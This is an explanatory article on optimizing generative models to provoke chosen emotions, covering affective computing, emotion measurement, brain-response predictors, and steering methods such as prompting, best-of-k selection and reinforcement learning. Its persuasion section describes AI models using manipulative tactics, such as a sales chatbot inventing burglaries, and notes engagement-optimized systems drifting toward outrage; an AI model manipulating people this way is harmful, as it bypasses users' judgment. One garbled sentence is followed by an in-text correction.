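# Optimizing generative models to provoke specific human emotions

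## What does it mean to optimize a machine for a human emotion?

A generative model is a program that has learned from many examples to produce new pictures, text, speech or video. Optimizing one for an emotion means adjusting it, or selecting from its output, until the result makes people feel a particular emotion, such as fear, outrage, sadness or awe. Sometimes this is the whole purpose, as with the Nightmare Machine, a website of computer-generated horror faces that MIT News' *Nightmare on Ames Street* presented to the public at Halloween 2016. In other cases it is unintended. A company that tunes a system for clicks or long conversations may end up with one that makes people angry or attached, if those feelings keep them using it.

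### Recognizing, expressing and evoking

The engineering side of the subject begins with affective computing, the branch of computer science that deals with emotion. The MIT engineer Rosalind Picard (1997), in *Affective Computing*, defined it as computing that "relates to, arises from, or deliberately influences emotions". That covers three different tasks, which people often run together:

- Recognizing an emotion means inferring it from a face, a voice, a text or a pulse.
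- Expressing an emotion means producing a face, voice or sentence that shows it, whether or not anyone comes to feel it.
- Evoking an emotion means causing a person to feel it.

A picture of a weeping man expresses sadness, but it may evoke sadness, pity, embarrassment, or nothing in the people who see it. A picture of an empty hospital corridor at night expresses no emotion and can still frighten people. A generator that has learned to make "sad" pictures from labels of what pictures show will therefore produce weeping faces, but only viewers can say whether those pictures make them sad.

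Most of Picard's book is about recognizing and expressing emotion, but evoking it was part of the idea from the start. In a 1995 technical report, also titled *Affective Computing*, Picard imagined a computer piano teacher that watches the pupil's face as well as the pupil's playing. If the pupil is pleased and doing well, the teacher moves on to harder exercises. If it detects frustration and many wrong notes, it slows down and offers encouragement. The aim is to maximize pleasure and interest while minimizing distress, which makes the piano teacher an early sketch of a machine that adjusts itself to change how someone feels. The report's definition of the field also includes computing that "influences" emotions, without the word "deliberately", so it fits the accidental cases rather better. In a later paper Picard described systems at the MIT Media Lab that try to elicit frustration as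 well as detect it. By 2010, Picard (2010) remarked in *Affective Computing*, some people found it hard to believe the field had once seemed ludicrous.

Generative models added control over the stimulus. The imaginary piano teacher chooses among exercises, whereas an image generator can make a new picture and then a thousand variants of it. An affective lever is any feature that the system can vary to raise or lower an emotion, such as the darkness of a picture, the tempo of a piece of music, or the choice between "hurt" and "butchered" in a news story. *Nightmare Machine* (Yanardag, Obradovich and colleagues, 2021) called the step from detecting emotion to inducing it "a big leap".

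Current work on AI models still distinguishes expressed from evoked emotion, though the distinction is hard to apply cleanly. *E³mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models judge emotion in 2,524 videos. For each video, the model must identify either what the people on screen express or what the scene evokes in a viewer. Face-detection software did the first sorting, placing clips with a clearly visible face in the "expressed" group. This method is convenient but crude, since a face can also move a viewer, and Gao and colleagues accept that one clip may involve both kinds of emotion. Even so, the models performed markedly better on one kind than on the other.

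### Describing and measuring a feeling

Before anyone can raise an emotion, they need a way to say which emotion they mean. One tradition uses named categories. On this view a limited number of basic emotions, usually including fear, anger, disgust, sadness and happiness, each have their own causes and their own pattern of bodily and behavioural response. The other tradition uses scales. Valence is how pleasant a feeling is, arousal is how activated the person is, and any feeling is a point on those two axes. *Happiness feels light and sadness feels heavy*, a study of where in the body people feel emotions, counts the choice between *Happiness feels light and sadness feels heavy*|

 

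(Correction: the sentence just above came out garbled, with a broken source marker. It should read as follows, and the section continues from there.)

The choice between categories and scales is one of the major controversies in emotion research, according to *Happiness feels light and sadness feels heavy*, a study of how emotions feel in the body.

A system that aims only for low valence and high arousal may provoke either fear or anger, because both are unpleasant and highly activated. Some researchers add a third scale, dominance, which measures how much in control a person feels and helps separate the two. Named categories have a different weakness, because people often feel several emotions at once. Gao and colleagues use both scales and categories, and when they score a model's answers, they penalize mistaking anger for joy more heavily than mistaking surprise for joy.

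Researchers then have three ways to find out what someone feels: ask, record the body, or watch what the person does.

Researchers usually ask people about their emotions with a questionnaire. Yanardag and colleagues used short versions of two common ones. In the short Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), people rate five positive states (active, determined, attentive, inspired, alert) and five negative ones (afraid, nervous, upset, hostile, ashamed). In the short State-Trait Anxiety Inventory (STAI), they rate on a four-point scale how calm, tense, upset, relaxed, content and worried they feel. Researchers add up the answers, so someone who feels ashamed and someone who feels afraid can get the same negative score. *The Discrete Emotions Questionnaire* points out that most self-report questionnaires measure broad positive and negative feeling rather than particular emotions.

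To compare scores between groups, researchers often use Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures the spread of individual scores. Suppose people who look at eerie pictures average 44 on an anxiety scale, people who look at plain ones average 40, and the standard deviation in each group is 10. Then d is (44 − 40) / 10 = 0.4. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.4 means that a random viewer of the eerie pictures is more anxious than a random viewer of the plain ones about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the pictures made no difference.

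Another problem with self-reports is that people may report the feeling they think the researcher expects. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 effects from 52 studies that manipulated such expectations. On average, answers moved toward the hypothesis by 0.21 on a measure closely related to d. The effects varied widely, and the effect in a new study would be expected to fall between 0.89 toward the hypothesis and 0.46 away from it.

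Newer online evidence is more reassuring. In *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments*, Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) told some of their 2,252 participants what the researchers expected. In a game about sharing a dollar, 57% of those told that people would give more thought the hypothesis was about generosity, compared with 14% of those told nothing. Yet the two groups gave almost the same amount, 35 cents and 32 cents. Across all three experiments, any effect of expectation was probably smaller than d = 0.20. But the tasks concerned money, a moral dilemma and attitudes to groups, and none measured mood. A fear questionnaire given straight after horror pictures makes the expected answer easy to guess, so a small rise in reported fear deserves more suspicion than a large one. Expecting to be afraid may also make people actually afraid,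 in which case their reports are accurate but the pictures are only part of the cause.

*In (visual) search for a new distraction*, a study of ways to control emotion, used a partial check on whether expectation explains what participants report feeling. It asked people to imagine how they would feel, without putting them through the experience. If their guesses differ from what other participants report after the experience, expectation is a poor explanation of the reports.

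Bodily signals can be measured without a questionnaire but are harder to interpret. Sweating briefly changes the skin's electrical conductance. This skin conductance response indicates arousal, as does a widening pupil, but neither distinguishes terror from delight. Picard noted in 1995 that heart rate also rises with exercise. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) combined 202 laboratory studies to test whether each emotion has its own bodily signature. Many measures rose when people felt emotions, but the pattern did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another.

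Small details of the set-up also matter. In *Emotional Responses to Naturalistic and AI-generated Affective Pictures*, Gilbert, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed pictures to 109 people in two rounds. Ratings and brain recordings separated emotional pictures from neutral ones in both rounds, but pupil size did so only in the second. The black background in the first round had set off a strong light reflex in the eye, so the researchers replaced it with grey for the second.

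The cheapest thing for companies to observe is behaviour, such as clicks, replies, shares, time spent and return visits. The natural unit for changes in behaviour is often the percentage point. If 20 of every 100 readers share a calm post and 26 of every 100 share an angry version, sharing has risen by 6 percentage points, or by 30% in relative terms. The first figure shows more clearly that, on balance, 94 of every 100 readers did not change what they did. Behaviour is also an imprecise guide to feeling. Siegel and colleagues observe that people cry, shout, smile or freeze in anger. Similarly, a reader may share a post out of outrage, amusement or habit.

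### The optimization loop

Systems that optimize for emotion, by design or by accident, run the same loop. The system generates outputs and obtains a number for each, called the optimization signal. It then either selects the outputs with the highest numbers or updates the generator to make high-scoring outputs more likely, and the loop repeats. Selection doesn't change the generator. For example, a composer could produce a thousand tracks and keep the ten that listeners rate saddest.

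The system looks for settings $\theta$ that maximize the average signal $E[s(x)]$, where $x$ is an output of the generator with those settings. Its builders may instead want a large average of $e(x,u)$, the emotion that output $x$ evokes in user $u$. The signal $s$ is a proxy for that emotion that is easier to measure, and maximizing it strengthens the emotion only to the extent that $e$ increases with $s$.

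Human labels, which people give by voting, rating or comparing, are the most direct of the four common signals. Comparing is easier than scoring, which is why Gao and colleagues had people judge pairs of videos for most of their collection. But a label can fail to capture what the person felt. Yanardag and colleagues note that a visitor to their website who votes "scary" may only mean that the face looks the way frightening pictures usually do.

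Labels are also slow to collect, so developers often train a second model to predict them. This model, called a reward model when its score guides the generator, can cheaply judge millions of outputs. But optimizing for its score can exploit its mistakes. If it overrates dark pictures, the loop will produce dark pictures, whether or not they frighten anyone.

A system can instead use a person's live response, as the imaginary piano teacher does. This lets it adapt to one individual and to a passing mood, but faces and heartbeats are ambiguous. The remaining signal is a behavioural metric such as clicks or session length, which does not measure emotion. If outrage brings clicks, though, a system that maximizes clicks will tend to find what provokes outrage, even if its developers never thought about emotion.

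### Four tests of reliability

The claim that a machine can reliably evoke an emotion could mean several things, and it may be true of a system in some senses but not others.

1. Does the emotion rise against a neutral control? Some people must see ordinary material, chosen at random to do so, because mood also shifts with boredom, fatigue and the experience of being in a study.
2. Does it rise against unoptimized output of the same system? Suppose optimized faces raise anxiety by d = 0.50 over ordinary photographs, and unoptimized faces from the same generator raise it by 0.45. The machine is unsettling, but the optimization has contributed almost nothing. This comparison is the one that bears on whether the loop works.
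3. Is the effect specific to that emotion? Pictures that raise fear, disgust and sadness equally are unpleasant rather than frightening in particular. A total score for negative feeling cannot show the difference, and after Siegel and colleagues' results bodily signals look unlikely to rescue it. Researchers need separate questions about separate emotions.
4. Does it hold across people and over time? In Gilbert and colleagues' study 86 of the 109 participants were women, and the average age was 19. A result from such a group may not carry over to older people or other countries, and a picture that startles on Monday may bore by Friday.

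For systems that adapt to each user, the last test should apply to the procedure rather than to any single picture. Such a system might frighten one person with spiders and another with deep water. Its procedure could be very reliable even though no single picture would work on everybody.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Evoking an emotion is different from persuading someone, and persuasion is not always wrong. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" to mean any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion relies on facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence that the person can examine. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts.

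An emotional appeal can be legitimate persuasion or manipulation. A doctor who shows a smoker a scan of their own lungs may cause real fear, but the fear fits the evidence, and the patient can ask about that evidence. A sales chatbot that invents a wave of burglaries to sell an alarm is manipulating the customer, even if the customer feels only mildly uneasy. Cases are harder to judge when every statement is true but the vivid ones draw attention away from the rest. A charity appeal built around one suffering child may help a donor grasp what a statistic means, or may stop the donor from asking where the money goes.

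Akbulut and colleagues separate propensity, how often a model uses manipulative tactics, from efficacy, how much people's beliefs or actions then change. They consider the tactics harmful in themselves, because trying to bypass someone's judgment disrespects that person even when it fails. They call the second measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because a person who changes position after a conversation may have responded to the honest arguments in it.

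## Can a machine predict what people will feel?

When an optimization loop uses a predicted emotion as its signal, its success depends on how accurate the prediction is. Researchers have built two main kinds of predictor. One predicts which emotion a picture will evoke, and the other estimates the brain activity the picture will cause.

### Guessing the most common answer

*EmoGenie* (Xing, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests emotion in computer-generated pictures using 800 prompts. Half describe a person showing an emotion, such as a teenage passenger with a slightly tightened jaw for mild anger. The other half describe a scene meant to make the viewer feel an emotion, such as an endless dark corridor for fear. Eight image generators each made one picture per prompt, for a total of 6,400.

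Fifteen people then labelled every picture. For pictures of a person showing an emotion, they chose the emotion shown. For the scenes, they chose the main emotion they felt and rated its valence, arousal and dominance on nine-point scales. The most common label became the correct answer in a quiz for 15 multimodal models, which take in pictures as well as text. The table shows how often five of the models correctly answered questions about the emotion in a single picture.

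| Model | Expressed emotion | Evoked emotion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 87.4% | 73.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 87.2% | 73.6% |
| InternVL3-8B (open model) | 90.9% | 73.3% |
| EmoCaliber (specialized for emotion) | 87.6% | 78.9% |
| EmoProbe (trained on EmoGenie's labels) | 76.1% | 75.1% |

The general-purpose models in the table scored 13 to 18 points lower on what a picture evokes than on what a face expresses. Some questions needed only a yes or no, so 74% is less impressive than if the model always had to pick one of eight emotions. EmoProbe, which Xing and colleagues trained on part of the human labels, scored almost the same on both tasks, but mainly because it did worse on faces than the general-purpose models.

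The models are much better at judging how pleasant a feeling is than how intense it is. Xing and colleagues measured this with correlations, where 1 means a model ranks pictures exactly as viewers' average ratings do and 0 means no relation. Seven general-purpose open models scored between 0.65 and 0.78 on valence (pleasantness), but only 0.23 to 0.39 on arousal (intensity) and −0.17 to 0.20 on dominance (the feeling of being in control). EmoProbe's training raised the figures to 0.84, 0.48 and 0.63. Gao and colleagues found that models were persistently weak on the same scales with videos. A developer who used a general-purpose model as the signal could probably steer pictures from pleasant to unpleasant. Steering between fear and anger would be harder, because those differ mainly in dominance.

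The same labels show how often the image generators evoked the requested emotion. Alibaba's Qwen-Image did best, with the requested emotion getting the most votes or tying for the most on 77% of its scenes. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 reached 75%, compared with 91% when asked to show an emotion on a person. Every generator succeeded on at least 88% of contentment prompts, but none got past 38% on anger prompts, such as one describing graffiti across a freshly painted wall. Viewers of the anger scenes often reported disgust instead.

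These figures probably overstate how much the pictures moved people. The eight options for evoked emotion did not include "nothing", so someone who felt indifferent to a picture of a glacier still had to choose an emotion, and "awe" is the obvious choice. The labels are therefore better evidence of which emotion a picture suggests than of whether anyone felt it strongly.

### Why disagreement limits accuracy

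Suppose 60% of viewers feel fear at a picture and 40% do not. A model given only the picture can't distinguish between viewers, so its best single guess is "fear", which is wrong for 40% of them. If it instead answered "fear" at random 60% of the time, it would be right with a probability of only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Even a better model of pictures can't exceed 60% accuracy here without information about the viewer.

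More generally, let $p_k$ be the share of viewers who feel emotion $k$. The ceiling on accuracy is the largest of these shares, $p_{\max}$. Two viewers picked at random name the same emotion with probability $A = \sum_k p_k^2$, and a little algebra shows that

$$A \le p_{\max} \le \sqrt{A}.$$

So the rate at which people agree with each other puts bounds on how well any model can do.

Xing and colleagues report chance-corrected agreement of 0.68 for expressed emotion and 0.45 for evoked emotion. Undoing the correction gives a raw agreement of roughly 45% to 52% for evoked emotion, so two people looking at the same scene named the same feeling about half the time. By the inequality, even a perfect model of the pictures would correctly predict an individual annotator's answer between 45% and 72% of the time. For expressed emotion, the same calculation gives 68% to 85%.

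The scores in the table can exceed these ceilings because the quiz counts the most common answer as correct. On the 60/40 picture, answering "fear" gets full marks. Xing and colleagues also left out pictures with tied votes wherever a question needed a single right answer. Likewise, any classifier trained on a crowd's majority votes, such as the one trained on visitors' votes for the Nightmare Machine, learns what most voters say.

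Predicting a group's overall reaction is enough for some purposes. A film studio that wants a poster to frighten more people only has to know that one design frightens 60% of viewers and another 50%. A model could predict these percentages accurately without identifying which viewers will be afraid.

### Faces and emotional-intelligence tests

A system could try to get that information by watching the viewer's face, as Picard's imaginary piano teacher does. The high scores for expressed emotion are limited evidence that this would work, because the correct answer in EmoGenie is whatever onlookers see in the face. The people in those pictures don't exist, so nobody can ask them what they feel.

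Psychologists disagree about how much a real face reveals. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Lisa Feldman Barrett, Ralph Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They found that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but that expressions of the same emotion vary across cultures and situations, and may vary in one person from one occasion to the next. A scowl can also accompany other states, such as concentration. They concluded that software which infers feelings from facial movements without considering context is at best incomplete.

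Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter and colleagues responded in the same journal with *Mapping the Passions* (2019), arguing that six emotions with six standard faces are too narrow a basis for judging expression. They argued that people reliably distinguish dozens of emotions, especially when researchers also study the voice and body, and that a richer model would capture much of what the six-face scheme misses.

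The two sides disagree about how much emotion a better reading of faces could infer, but neither claims that six expressions simply match six emotions. Much of the evidence that expressions are reliable is agreement among observers, which shows that an expression has a shared meaning but not that the person making it feels the emotion. For example, most onlookers take a polite smile as a sign of happiness, so a model rewarded for making people smile could end up eliciting many smiles that are only polite.

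Language models have become good at emotional-intelligence tests. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro (2025) gave five standard tests to six models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek V3. Stronger models have appeared since. The questions describe a situation and ask, for example, what the person in it probably feels, or which response would handle the emotion best. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the original validation studies.

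This is good evidence that models know which emotions usually go with which situations, but weak evidence that they can predict a particular person's feelings. The test supplies the relevant facts, while a real user may not mention the bereavement that makes a joke painful. The answer key comes from theory or expert judgment about a typical person, and the characters are fictional, so they have no feelings to measure. A proper test would have the model predict a particular person's reaction, show that person the material, and compare the prediction with both the person's report and a simple guess based on the average reaction.

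### From brain scans to new pictures

Brain recordings seem to offer a way around ambiguous labels and faces. The usual tool is functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. Jang and Kragel (2025), in *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, used it to design pictures for the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that scientists have long associated with fear. Their method has four steps:

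1. **Record the brain.** Twenty people watched the film *500 Days of Summer* in a scanner.
2. **Turn the film into numbers.** Jang and Kragel fed every fifth frame to EmoNet, a neural network that sorts scenes into 20 emotion categories. They took 4,096 numbers from one of its last layers as a description $f(x)$ of each frame $x$.
3. **Fit an encoding model.** For each person, a regression found weights $w$ that best turned those numbers into the measured activity. Leaving out the delay in blood flow, the predicted activity for a picture is $w \cdot f(x)$.
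4. **Search for pictures.** A deep generator $G$ turns a code $z$ into a picture. An evolutionary algorithm tries many codes, favours those with high predicted activity, varies them and tries again. It is looking for the code that maximizes $w \cdot f(G(z))$.

Step 4 uses a predicted brain response as the signal for the optimization loop, and the prediction is the weak point. On parts of the film that Jang and Kragel had held back, predicted and actual amygdala activity correlated at only about 0.05, compared with 0.22 in the early visual areas. The amygdala correlation is better than chance, but it corresponds to well under 1% of the variation. Much of the rest is probably noise that no model could predict.

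Jang and Kragel also ran the model on standard photographs that other people had rated for emotion. Predicted amygdala activity rose somewhat with pleasantness, rose with the amount of fine detail in the picture, and did not vary with arousal. Among unpleasant photographs, the more unpleasant ones scored higher, and among pleasant photographs, the more pleasant ones did. A high-scoring picture might therefore be pleasant, unpleasant or just detailed.

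Jang and Kragel tested the synthesized pictures only on the encoding models and did not show them to people in the experiment. For three of the amygdala's four subregions, pictures designed for that subregion raised its predicted activity more than other pictures did. Jang and Kragel also note that the film may have evoked little acute fear, which would leave the models with few examples of it.

### Trying the pictures on people

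Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroVolve*, did take the step from model to people. They built encoding models from the brain scans of eight people who each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs, and averaged the eight models' predictions. One set of models guided the search, and another set, built on a different image-recognition network, scored the finished pictures, so a picture was less likely to succeed just by exploiting one model's mistakes.

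The search began with 65 photographs whose predicted amygdala response was close to zero. It changed each one step by step, once toward a high predicted response and once toward a low one. The pictures pushed toward a high response mostly turned into faces with strong expressions, including smiles, open mouths and visible teeth. Those pushed toward a low response turned into buildings, vehicles and other human-made outdoor structures.

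Six new people then saw these pictures in a scanner. For comparison, they also saw the photographs, from a set of 72,000, whose predicted responses were highest, lowest and closest to zero. The generated "high" pictures produced clearly more amygdala activity than the near-zero photographs they had started from. The "low" pictures produced somewhat less, but the difference was not statistically significant.

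The generated pictures also did no better than the best existing photographs. Chen and colleagues had shown that a loop could move a real brain response in the intended direction, but anyone with the same encoding model and a large photo collection could have got a similar response by choosing pictures from the collection. The main analysis averaged the six people's responses and compared pictures, so it is better evidence about whether the effect holds for other pictures than about whether it holds for other people.

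The experiment measured amygdala activity rather than reported feeling, so it doesn't show whether anyone was frightened, and the many smiles are a reason for caution about assuming so. In *A distributed fMRI-based signature for the subjective experience of fear*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2021) scanned 67 people who looked at pictures of threatening situations and rated their fear from 1 to 5. They then trained models to estimate the ratings from brain activity and tested them on people left out of the training. A model that used only the amygdala reached a correlation of 0.26 with the ratings, while one that used the whole brain reached 0.57. Fear seems to involve many brain regions at once, so exciting the amygdala produces only part of the pattern.

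Even the whole-brain model predicts an individual's fear only roughly. Zhou and colleagues found that, from picture to picture, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with a person's ratings, which corresponds to about 14% of the variation in those ratings. The model had an unusual advantage because it used a scan of the person reacting to each picture. It also failed to distinguish a cue that warned of an electric shock from a harmless one. Such warnings raise skin conductance, but the bodily response to a threat and the feeling of fear do not always occur together.

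### What Meta's brain model can do

*A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, the most ambitious predictor of brain responses, which was built at Meta. The model uses video, sound and text to predict activity across the brain second by second. D'Ascoli and colleagues trained it on about 450 hours of brain scans from 25 people, then tested it on recordings from 695 others.

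Meta says TRIBE v2 can make predictions for new people, languages and tasks, and its results for group averages are strong. On one large set of brain recordings of people watching films, its predictions correlated at nearly 0.4 with the group's average response. That is about twice the correlation between the median participant's own scan and the group average. A single scan contains noise and personal quirks, while the model predicts what people have in common. Tuning the model on at most an hour of one person's recordings improved its predictions for that person.

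TRIBE v2's gaps matter more for an emotion optimizer. Its correlations were two to three times lower below the cortex, where the amygdala lies, than in the cortex. The test closest to emotion compared sentences about emotional pain with sentences about physical pain, and TRIBE v2 correctly predicted greater activity in two regions. This shows that the brain handles the two topics differently, but not how upset a listener became.

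Still pictures are a further problem, because TRIBE v2 was trained on video, sound and text. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026) worked around this by turning each picture into a motionless three-second video, which is very different from the model's training material. By default, TRIBE v2 also predicts a population's response rather than a particular person's.

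D'Ascoli and colleagues checked the predictions against the brain activity of people responding to existing films, stories and experimental materials. The tests therefore do not show whether a generator could use TRIBE v2 to design a video that produces a chosen brain response, let alone a chosen feeling.

### Pictures made to excite an artificial network

Images can also be generated without brain data or emotion labels. In *Assessment of human emotional reactions to visual stimuli*, Marczak-Czajka, Redgrave and colleagues (2024) started from grey noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to increase activity in one layer of Inception, a network built to recognize objects. This "deep dream" technique produces hallucinatory patterns with no scene or story. They made five pictures for each of 144 layers, 720 in total, and asked 150 people online to each rate 48 of them for valence and arousal,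 using sliders from 0 to 100.

Only some layers' pictures moved the ratings away from the neutral midpoint of 50, and a layer's depth in the network had no clear relation to the feeling. Six simple properties of the pictures, including hue, brightness and clutter, accounted for 37% of the differences in arousal between layers, though one measure of clutter went with higher arousal and another with lower. The same properties accounted for only about 3% of the differences in valence, which could easily be chance. A plausible reason is that pleasantness depends more on what a picture shows, and these pictures show nothing recognizable.

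The study tested people, but it was limited because participants saw no ordinary pictures for comparison. It also never treated a layer's activity as a prediction of emotion, so the results show that such patterns can shift ratings, but not that anyone can use them to provoke a chosen emotion.

People reacted very differently to some of the pictures. For one layer, the ratings formed two clusters, with some viewers calm and pleased and others agitated and displeased. The average falls between the clusters, so a predictor trained on averages could score a divisive picture the same as a dull one. Each layer had only about 50 raters, and Marczak-Czajka and colleagues picked the striking cases from 144, so some of the splits may be due to chance. If a split is real, though, a system given each viewer's group could use the same picture to soothe one person and upset another.

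## How is a generator steered toward a chosen emotion?

A predictor estimates how people will react to a picture but doesn't make one. To make a generator produce frightening or sad material, developers can ask for the emotion in the prompt, add the emotion as a separate input, generate several candidates and keep the best, or retrain the generator to earn higher scores. These methods range from prompting, which involves no optimization, to retraining, which changes the generator itself.

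### Asking in the prompt

*Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts* (2026) compared prompts for getting a language model to answer in a chosen emotional tone. A program scored how well the answers conveyed the tone. The best prompt included one human-written example for each emotion and scored 0.785. Prompts with examples written by a language model scored 0.605, and those with examples from a general dataset scored 0.533. Neither beat the best prompt without examples.

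Image generators follow such requests unevenly, as their failures with anger in EmoGenie showed. They may also add emotion that nobody asked for. *Generating Fearful Images* (Mehta and Buntain, 2024) studied pictures that people had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion and the prompts they had typed. One classifier estimated the emotions in the pictures, and another estimated those in the prompts. Excitement was the most common emotion in the prompts, at 43%, while fear accounted for only 5%. In the pictures, fear was the most common, at 33%. When Mehta and Buntain gave 200 of the prompts to OpenAI's GPT-4o, fear was again the most common, at 38%.

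Buntain argues in Maryland Today's *How Images Reflect AI's Dark 'Spiral'* that frightening and hostile pictures get more reactions online, so generators that learn from online material pick up the same slant. Their output then circulates online and may end up in the next round of training data. The study measured pictures and prompts rather than training data, so it doesn't test this explanation. Buntain suggests giving users a slider for emotional tone.

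The lean itself is also uncertain, because a classifier judged the emotion and no viewers reported what they felt. The classifier had to name an emotion even for a dull picture, as did the viewers in EmoGenie. Mehta and Buntain checked 200 of its labels themselves and accepted 86%, but agreeing with a label is easier than choosing the same one independently.

The size of the lean also depends on which classifier labels the prompts. Negative emotions total 54% for the Stable Diffusion pictures and 20% for the prompts, a gap of 34 percentage points. When Mehta and Buntain tried a second text classifier, it put the negative share of the prompts at 40%, which cuts the gap to 14 points. The lean also cannot be overwhelming when a prompt clearly asks for something pleasant, since the generators in EmoGenie did well on contentment prompts.

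### Making the emotion an input

A word like "awe" gives an image generator little to draw. Yang, Feng and Huang (2024) built *EmoGen* to fix this. Its only input is one of eight emotions. They first trained a network to place pictures with the same emotion label close together. To generate awe, the system picks a random point in the awe cluster, and a second network converts that point into the kind of signal Stable Diffusion normally gets from a text prompt.

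Training pushed these translations toward recognizable objects and scenes, most strongly when the content was closely tied to one emotion. For example, snowy mountains are associated with awe and cemeteries with sadness, whereas trees appear with every emotion and so carry little emotional information.

A classifier recognized the intended emotion in 76% of the resulting pictures, compared with 71% for ordinary Stable Diffusion. When Yang and colleagues asked 14 people which emotion best described a picture, 82% of the answers matched the target. When asked why, people cited the content in 88% of their answers. A picture's content therefore seems to influence emotion more than its colours or style do, at least for pictures from a system built around content.

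Later systems take numbers for valence and arousal alongside an ordinary prompt, which allows finer control. But the image can then stop matching the prompt. *Balancing Emotional Alignment and Semantic Consistency in Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from an earlier system, EmotiCrafter. Given the prompt "a sunny meadow", EmotiCrafter produced a festival at the highest valence and arousal and a night scene at the lowest. When asked for a boy reading a comic book under a tree, it produced a picture of a cat at the cheerful extreme.

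### Steering a video model from inside

It is also possible to change the emotion without retraining anything. Wang, Zhyldyzbekov and colleagues (2026), in *EmoWorld*, took 649 neutral panoramas and had an image editor make emotional versions with the same layout. This gave them 3,244 pairs covering 27 emotions. They ran both pictures of each pair through a video model and averaged the differences in its internal activity, which gave a direction $d$ for each emotion. While the model generates a new video, the system replaces its internal state $h$ with

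$$h + \gamma d,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. This mainly changes light and atmosphere. Separate controls add objects, such as flowers or a barricade, and set when each change happens, so a street can slowly become threatening.

In the first of two human studies, 60 participants saw pairs of videos and knew the target emotion. Wang and colleagues kept the answers of 54. These participants thought the steered video matched the target atmosphere better than a video made with the prompt alone in 66% of comparisons. For changes from one emotion to another, they preferred the system to a simpler blending method 71% of the time.

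In the second study, 48 people watched nine clips each and described the beginning, middle and end in their own emotional words. CLIP, a model that represents text and images in a shared space, then measured how far the descriptions moved from the starting emotion toward the target. The average movement was 0.059 for Wang and colleagues' system and 0.030 for simple blending, and their system did better in eight of nine matched sets of clips. This is stronger evidence than the pairwise study because viewers were not told the target emotion. However, the movement has no natural unit, so it is a poor guide to how strong the emotion was.

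### Keeping the best of k

Selection uses a reward model $r$, which gives each output a score. The system makes $k$ outputs from the original generator and keeps the one with the highest score:

$$x^* = \text{the } x_i \text{ with the largest } r(x_i), \qquad i = 1, \dots, k.$$

Suppose a generator's pictures evoke an average fear of 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 1.5. The reward model's scores have the same average and spread, both follow bell curves, and the correlation between them is 0.5. Among eight random pictures, the highest score is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean:

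- average score of the winner: 4 + 1.42 × 1.5 = 6.1
- average fear it evokes: 4 + 0.5 × 1.42 × 1.5 = 5.1

The winning picture is more frightening than a random one, but only by half as much as its score suggests, so a developer who reports the score is claiming twice the real effect.

Selection can't take the system far from the original generator. A picture has at most $k$ chances to appear among the candidates, so selection makes it at most $k$ times as likely. With $k = 8$, a picture the generator would make once in a million tries is still very rare.

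*Make Me Happier* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a closely related method to edit existing pictures so that they evoke a chosen emotion. Its system, EmoEditor, edits the picture, and a classifier checks the result. The system stops if the classifier gives the target emotion more than 80% confidence and the edit is neither too similar to the original nor too different from it. Otherwise it edits its latest attempt again. If no attempt meets both conditions within 30 tries, it keeps the one with the highest confidence.

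The classifier labelled 50% of the final pictures as having the target emotion, compared with 5% when Lin and colleagues removed the checking. They acknowledge that this measure may favour their system, because the same classifier also chose the pictures. They also asked 417 people to each compare 100 pairs of pictures, with one picture from their system and the other from one of five other methods, and choose the one that more strongly evoked the target emotion in them.

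People chose EmoEditor's picture 56% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The classifier assigned the target emotion to 50% of EmoEditor's pictures and to an average of 13% of the other methods' pictures. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but most of EmoEditor's large advantage on the classifier measure seems to have made little difference to people.

### Training the generator on the reward

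Reinforcement learning changes the generator so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Call the original generator $\pi_0$ and the new one $\pi$. Training looks for the $\pi$ that maximizes

$$E[r(x)] - \beta D(\pi, \pi_0).$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for drifting from the original. $D$ is the average of $\log(\pi(x)/\pi_0(x))$ over the new generator's outputs, and it is zero if nothing has changed. If training finds the exact maximum, the new probability of each output is proportional to

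$$\pi_0(x) e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, a one-point advantage in score multiplies an output's likelihood relative to another by $e^2$, or about 7.4. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. A weak penalty therefore lets the generator concentrate on outputs that the original generator would almost never have made. Selecting the best of eight outputs cannot do this.

The image and video systems below use Group Relative Policy Optimization. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of outputs. Training subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward, divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards, and makes the above-average outputs more likely.

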